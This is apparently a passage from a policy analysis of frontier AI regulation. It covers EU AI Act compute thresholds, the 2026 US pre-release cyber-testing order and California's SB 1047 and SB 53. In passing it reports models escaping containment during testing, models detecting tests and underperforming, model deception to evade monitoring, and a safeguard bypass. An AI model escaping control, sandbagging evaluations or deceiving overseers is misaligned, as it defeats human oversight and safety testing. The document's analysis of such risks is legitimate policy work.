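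An airline's refund agent would mainly have to tell passengers that they are dealing with a machine. If the airline used the same model to rank job applicants, the hiring system would be high-risk and the full set of duties would apply. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The model's developer has one set of duties, and whoever supplies or uses the agent has another.

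The rules for general-purpose models have two levels. The lower level covers models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties.

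The upper level covers models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their failures or misuse could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society across the EU. The exemption for open-source developers does not apply to these models.

### Crossing the line

A model has systemic risk under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Applying that definition requires deciding which models are the most advanced and what to compare. The Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. One worry that Wang and colleagues had about such thresholds doesn't apply here, because a climate model isn't general-purpose and so isn't covered, however much computing it takes.

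The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Crossing 10^25 is therefore sufficient but not necessary, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, the interim test for most models was simply whether training took more than 10^26 operations. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria for designation, of which there are seven:

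- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used in training, or a stand-in such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
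- the number of registered end users.

The last two do not measure ability. A mediocre model that thousands of firms depend on might qualify because one error in it would affect all of them.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since a training run this large takes months of planning, the notice may be due before the model exists. To rebut the presumption, the developer must supply evidence that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject its argument. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give objective, detailed and new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

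### Working out the number

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate multiplies the two together and then by six:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

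Llama 3.1's training compute was nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38 per cent of the higher threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU's threshold after training on 4.1 trillion tokens and the higher one after 41 trillion.

An inspector can check the result against the hardware. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16,000 chips need about 69 days to do this much computing. A developer that reported a tenth of the true figure would account for only about seven of those days and would have to explain how the chips were used for the other nine weeks.

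But the formula is easy to misapply. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Counting every parameter gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the EU's threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. The lower figure is right because parameters that aren't used for a token add no computation.

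### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the developer of a model above the computing-power threshold four further duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. These are process duties that don't specify any result the model has to achieve.

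The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter. Under it, a developer writes a safety framework and then assesses at least four risks for each model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
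- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

For each risk, the developer defines levels of danger, generally by what the model can do, and states in advance which levels it will accept and with what safeguards. It tests the model, usually with independent outside evaluators as well, and sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, before release. The deadline for a first report after a serious incident ranges from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as serious injury.

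Capability testing therefore has a large role in the EU's system, but only after the computing power used to train a model has brought it under the rules. The EU gives developers much discretion, as American rules do for meat plants, and involves industry heavily in writing standards. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this could weaken the constraints.

Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that refuses to sign still has the legal duties and must show some other way of meeting them.

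A business that modifies someone else's model can also become its provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, which for Llama 3.1 would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This excludes an airline that adapts a model to its refund policy, but it also excludes anyone who removes the safeguards from a published model, since that takes a tiny fraction of the computing power.

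### Puzzles about what to count

Dean Ball, who proposed giving certified developers immunity from some lawsuits, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan think that thresholds for individual models are outdated. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue for basing the trigger for regulation on the company instead. Part of their case is that measurement has become difficult, because developers now improve models in ways that a count of training operations captures badly or not at all.

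Small reasoning models are the hardest case for the EU's compute-based rules. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3 largely by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. According to DeepSeek's figures, this added only about 5 per cent to the chip-hours used to train V3. The scores below, also DeepSeek's, are for the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students.

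| Model | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Slightly more than V3 | 80% |

The EU presumes that the model with the worst score poses a systemic risk and makes no such presumption about the other two. One mathematics test is weak evidence about danger, and Llama was the oldest of the three. But if computing power is a good proxy for capability, a model trained with ten times as much should have some advantage, and here it scored lower.

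Reinforcement learning also makes the computing total harder to calculate. The model may attempt the same problem hundreds of times, so multiplying parameters by the tokens in a fixed dataset no longer gives the total. This problem grows as developers use more reinforcement learning. xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as matching the scale of its initial training. Under the Act's preamble, this computing counts, because the total includes any computing meant to enhance the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

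The answer is less satisfactory for synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. Suppose Llama 3.1 generates a trillion tokens to train a smaller model. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, so this would use 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2 per cent of the computation used to train Llama. That may be enough to give the smaller model many of Llama's abilities. Counting Llama's training towards the smaller model's total would put it over the EU's threshold, but would do the same to every model trained on a few thousand of Llama's answers, including very weak models. The preamble mentions generating the data but not training the model that generates it.

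Some computing happens only when a user asks a question. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 6.4 × 10^13 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the user has the model make 100 attempts, reasoning for 20,000 tokens each time, and pick the best one, it uses 2,000 times as many operations and will often do considerably better. This extra computing doesn't change the developer's training total, and the developer may never know it took place.

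Many small models can also work together. A company could train ten specialized models at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, including one to plan, one to write code and one to check the results. Their combined training compute would be eight times the EU's threshold, but no single model would cross it. The Commission could designate one of them, but Article 51 deals with models one at a time, so it isn't clear how the article would apply to the group.

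The setup around a model also affects how well it performs. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that Anthropic used to run vending machines. With a better model and a second agent as its "CEO", it did much better than before in Anthropic's offices. At The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

### The case for keeping it

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage of the preamble, a threshold should be a strong predictor of a model's capabilities and risk. After R1, it is hard to maintain that 10^25 FLOP is one. The threshold is better defended as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, proposes using computing to find the models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide what precautions they need. A filter can make many mistakes and still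 save the regulator work, as long as a better assessment follows.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. Ranking the two by computing power would therefore put them in the wrong order. But the EU's filter only has to select models for evaluation, and it would have selected both, because both were almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP.

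Computing power is also easy to check, and developers can estimate it before training starts, according to LawAI's paper on defining frontier models. A capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model, skilled testers and agreement on what to test. The AI Office could not run such tests on every model on the market. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

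Knowing early which models the rules cover became more important in 2026, after several companies' models got into outside systems while still in testing. A trigger based on a pre-release test would come too late for such cases. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some lawyers doubt that a law about placing products on the market applies that early. If they are right, an early trigger is much less useful, because the duties it triggers would start later.

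Reinforcement learning and synthetic data raise questions about which computation to count, and the Commission can settle most of them by specifying what goes into the total. Long reasoning and teams of small models are harder to deal with, but they are just as much of a problem for capability tests, because a tester who gives a model one attempt and no tools will also underestimate what a patient user can get from it. Replacing the computing threshold with tests would therefore not solve this problem. A trigger based on the company would avoid the need to add up computation, but it would no longer distinguish between models.

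That leaves capable models below the threshold, and their number will grow. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would match the performance of one trained with 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force.

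The Commission can change the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether it should raise or lower it. Dangerous abilities take less and less computing power to achieve, which is a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and those keep improving, which is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and most of them are now far behind the most advanced models. Defining the capabilities by comparison seems to be a mistake, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safe when a better one comes out, unless defences have improved too.

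If the Commission keeps the computing-power threshold at its current level, the treatment of capable models below it will depend on whether the Commission uses its power to designate them as posing systemic risk. Someone would first have to identify those models, which is the work the threshold was meant to avoid.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them and require changes, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

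The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

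On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could go further and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall may not achieve much, even for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can simply say it has shut one model down and is using another. He would prefer that regulators check whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code.

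OpenAI and Anthropic have since also received requests about their models' escapes from testing. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. On 25 November the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests. The Commission asked each company to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the company had changed as a result. None of these questions is about computing power, which matters only for deciding whether a developer is covered.

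Reported enforcement has so far consisted of questions, and staffing may limit further enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The same amendment that banned undressing tools postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission explained that technical standards and other support should be ready first. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can ask the developer of a large model how it tests for bioweapons risk, but a company that uses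 the same model to reject job applicants has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027.

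## The 2026 US federal review of new models: capability tested before release

The EU uses training compute to pick out models that might be dangerous. In June 2026 the US government set out to test models directly for one dangerous ability, breaking into computers. President Trump's executive order made the tests voluntary, but ten days after he signed it, officials used a different law to force two models off the market.

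### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Trump had promised to free AI companies from government constraints, but by early May his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A leaked draft order would reportedly have given agencies 90 days with each new model before its release (ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*).

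Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides this with the help of a classified test of hacking ability.
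2. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model next, so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, although press reports generally described them as a wait before public release. The text does not limit how long those partners have exclusive access to the model.

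Officials had 60 days to work out the details, but they intervened well before then. Anthropic had just released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the models, including that of its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

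Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at the government's request. Accounts differ on who chose them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that the administration had to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

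The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July. The limited release had lasted 13 days.

On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, but the official would not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day and had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still secret in mid-October.

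### A voluntary scheme or a licence

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of his Lawfare article (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI formally agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but only two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

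People with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the scheme involuntary licensing in practice. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had defended the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI even he warned that restricting access to the best American models risked undercutting the president's own strategy (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

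When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a "green light" to release GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official added that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

The text of the order is narrower than that. Its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore comply with the order and still block a model under export law. The official was right that the order requires no permission, but a developer that refused a government request would risk having its model blocked under export law.

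Rozenshtein (2026) explains how that law probably works in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, with no public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

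Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but sees a large gap in it. Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. They type questions and get answers from Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software this way. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government might instead argue that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

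### Which ability, what test and what appeal

The order covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at attacking computers. The EU's Code of Practice covers four risks, but focusing on hacking has the advantage that testers can often check the result by seeing whether a program breaks into its target.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark measuring when a model has become dangerous is a sounder basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. Its only objection is that Trump ruled out making the review compulsory. The argument is strong, because a good test would find a small model with exceptional hacking skills that any computing threshold could miss.

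Only the government and a few companies know what the test is and what score makes a model "covered". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress before the framework was finished, noted that the order did not define the term. It also warned of gaps if developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short.

Some secrecy about the test is sensible. Developers in China can train their models on the same kind of questions that later decide whether they pass, and a classified test makes that harder. A detailed list of hacking tasks might also help attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding the pass mark, the procedure or the rules for choosing partners. These could be published, just as schools tell pupils what an exam covers and what grade they need while keeping the questions secret.

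The secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly not shown the framework, so they may have to plan releases around rules that their larger competitors have read. Businesses that wanted early access were also widely confused about how to become a trusted partner, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. Conner imagines an administration giving a new model to one political party before an election and not to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under a secret procedure the excluded party might never find out.

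The dispute over Fable shows why an agreed threshold matters. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and repair its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass.

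The two sides applied different standards. Anthropic pointed out that every model would fail if getting past one safeguard were enough to fail it. Anthropic preferred to judge Fable by how much the model added to what attackers could already get elsewhere. That standard is more reasonable for a single decision but works badly as a permanent rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten models in a row could all pass if each were only slightly more dangerous than the one before. A fixed threshold avoids both problems if it is written down before a dispute begins.

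A developer that disagrees with the government has little recourse. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review, so a company challenging such a decision would probably have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

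Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that an emergency order to halt a model take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June to keep its order against Fable in force. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants free-speech protections in any licensing scheme for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Deadlines and court review would also answer the objection in *Bernstein*, the encryption case, that officials could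 delay a licence indefinitely.

### Why a low score proves little

Even a published test with a clear pass mark would be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in tests involving the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". On a separate set of hacking tasks, its scores rose as OpenAI let it reason for longer. A tester who gave the same model less time to reason would have concluded that it was less dangerous.

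How a test limits effort can also change which model looks better at hacking. On a third benchmark, GPT-5.6 was competitive with a preview version of Mythos while writing only about one-third as much text. A test that capped the length of each attempt might therefore rank GPT-5.6 higher, while one without a cap might show a tie.

Repeated attempts matter even more, because a criminal may make many more of them than a tester. If a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a working attack on each independent attempt, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.995^50 ≈ 0.78), while a criminal who makes 1,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. Repeated attempts are practical in hacking because an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software and knows immediately when something works.

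Government testers will struggle to match the effort that developers and outsiders put in. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. An agency would need about 970 of the same chips running continuously to do as much in 30 days. Outsiders looking for ways around the safeguards have no deadline and far outnumber government testers.

A model's own behaviour may distort its test results. Tests tend to look artificial, and in 2026 developers reported signs that their models could detect when they were being tested. A model that detects a test may respond more cautiously than it would to a customer, or perform below its ability. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or didn't use it. Testers can look for clues in the model's written reasoning, or retrain it to perform as well as it can on the task,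 but neither method is fully reliable.

A model's capabilities also depend on its scaffolding, meaning the tools and other agents it works with. GPT-5.6 came with a mode in which it directs other agents to speed up complex work, so a test of a single agent would miss part of what customers were buying. Users will also connect a model to tools that didn't exist when the government tested it. OpenAI acknowledged that no benchmark threshold can capture every such combination, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

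All of these errors make the score underestimate the model. (Overestimates happen too, for instance when a model has seen the answers in training, but a working attack on a real browser is hard to fake.) A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, while a low score is weak evidence that it is safe. This suggests that an agency should use the test to decide which models need precautions, and be much more reluctant to use it to clear a model permanently. It is also a reason not to rely on a single 30-day window. The agency should at least record how many attempts it made and with what tools, and test again when better tools appear.

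### From testing models to checking companies

The government's dispute with Anthropic began with a restriction on a capability and ended with a set of process duties negotiated with that one company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls within weeks, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

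The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, extended this approach to more of the industry. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The Accord calls for internal safety teams and outside auditors, with deadlines in December.

An auditor can check whether a company has a safety team, whether that team has the authority to delay a release and whether the company ran the tests it promised, without first deciding how dangerous a model is. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more generally that governments can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The Accord is voluntary, though, and a company can have all the right procedures and still release a dangerous model.

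ARI's proposal separates checking that a developer follows its own safety framework from checking that the framework is good enough. Private auditors could eventually help with the first, but ARI would always leave the second to the government. The second check requires judging what the model can do and whether the precautions are sufficient, so the measurement problems arise again. They are easier to manage in an audit because the examiner can return repeatedly and see the developer's own test results, including unpublished ones.

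### Which government may act

Congress has been considering who should regulate AI development. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formally introducing it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

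Under this draft, a rule's target would determine which government could make it. Trahan's office named some of the laws that would be affected, but the last two rows of the table are inferences from the draft's wording.

| State rule | Target | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Development | Overridden |
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Development | "Federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards |
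| Part of California's SB 942, on watermarks in generated content | Output, though a developer has to build the watermark in | Overridden |
| A ban on using biased software to hire people | Use | Probably unaffected |
| Ordinary product liability law | Defective design of any product | Probably unaffected, since it doesn't specifically regulate AI |

In place of the state rules, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks. These would cover risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, including risks from models used only inside the company. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. Frontier developers with less revenue would be exempt, and states could not impose development rules on them until the three years ended.

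The case for a single federal rule is strongest for catastrophic risks. A model that can attack power stations threatens every state, and the NSA has classified information that California's government doesn't. The case is much weaker for summaries of training data, which have little to do with national security. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. He noted that states had often acted on technology while Congress stalled.

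The line between rules on development and rules on deployment is unstable. Trahan's office put at least part of the watermark law on the development side, although a viewer would think of a watermark rule as a rule about images. A state law that forbade companies to offer a model until someone had tested its hacking ability would be even harder to classify. The company could call it a rule on development, because the test happens before release. The state could reply that the law restricts only deployment, since the company may build any model it likes. If Congress passed the draft as written, states would have a strong reason to phrase their safety rules as conditions on deployment, and courts would have to decide how much the phrasing matters.

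## From SB 1047 to SB 53: rules on how developers manage risk

The state frontier laws that the federal draft would absorb are mostly process rules. California's SB 53, the first of them, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a standard for the plan's quality. California chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

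### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Critics pointed out that falling computing prices would eventually bring ordinary models over that line, so a later amendment also required a training cost of at least $100 million, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A covered developer would have had three main duties:

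- Before training began, it had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.
- It had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.
- It had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

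Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court asks what a sensible developer would have done, regardless of the developer's own protocol. If a developer failed to meet that standard and a critical harm followed, the attorney general could have sued for damages. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the standard may partly have restated duties developers already had.

OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the risks were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which The Hill quotes, he said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to Michigan Public (2024), he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies.

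The first of these reasons supports covering more developers, while the second supports asking less of them. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duty of care. He therefore seems to have cared more about the duties than the threshold.

### What SB 53 requires

Between the two bills, an expert group that Newsom had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 builds on that report. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting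 its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, including models it has not released.

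The main document is the safety framework, which only large developers have to write. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, outside testing, the protection of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

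Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

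Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

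The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Because the period starts at discovery, a developer that monitors its models badly may get more time to report.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report a violation, or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

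Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that the changes had gutted it. Other employees can still rely on an older state law if they report illegal conduct. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal has much less protection, and quite a lot of dangerous conduct may be legal under SB 53.

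The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report critical incidents, but the statute sets no fine for those that don't.

### The developer writes the standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it is a violation. Massachusetts, by contrast, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan but not to follow it.

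Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help someone make pathogens. If the developer then releases a model without that test, it has broken California law, although no statute requires the test. A competitor that never made the promise could lawfully release an identical model without testing it.

John Bailey defends this approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The law firm Akerman compares such laws to securities regulation, which makes a company disclose its risks and leaves the judgement to others. The comparison is a little generous, because someone who might die in an engineered pandemic can't opt out of a developer's risks the way an investor who dislikes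 a disclosure can sell the shares. Somebody else, such as a large customer, an insurer or a legislator, has to respond to the disclosure on the public's behalf.

### New York and Illinois

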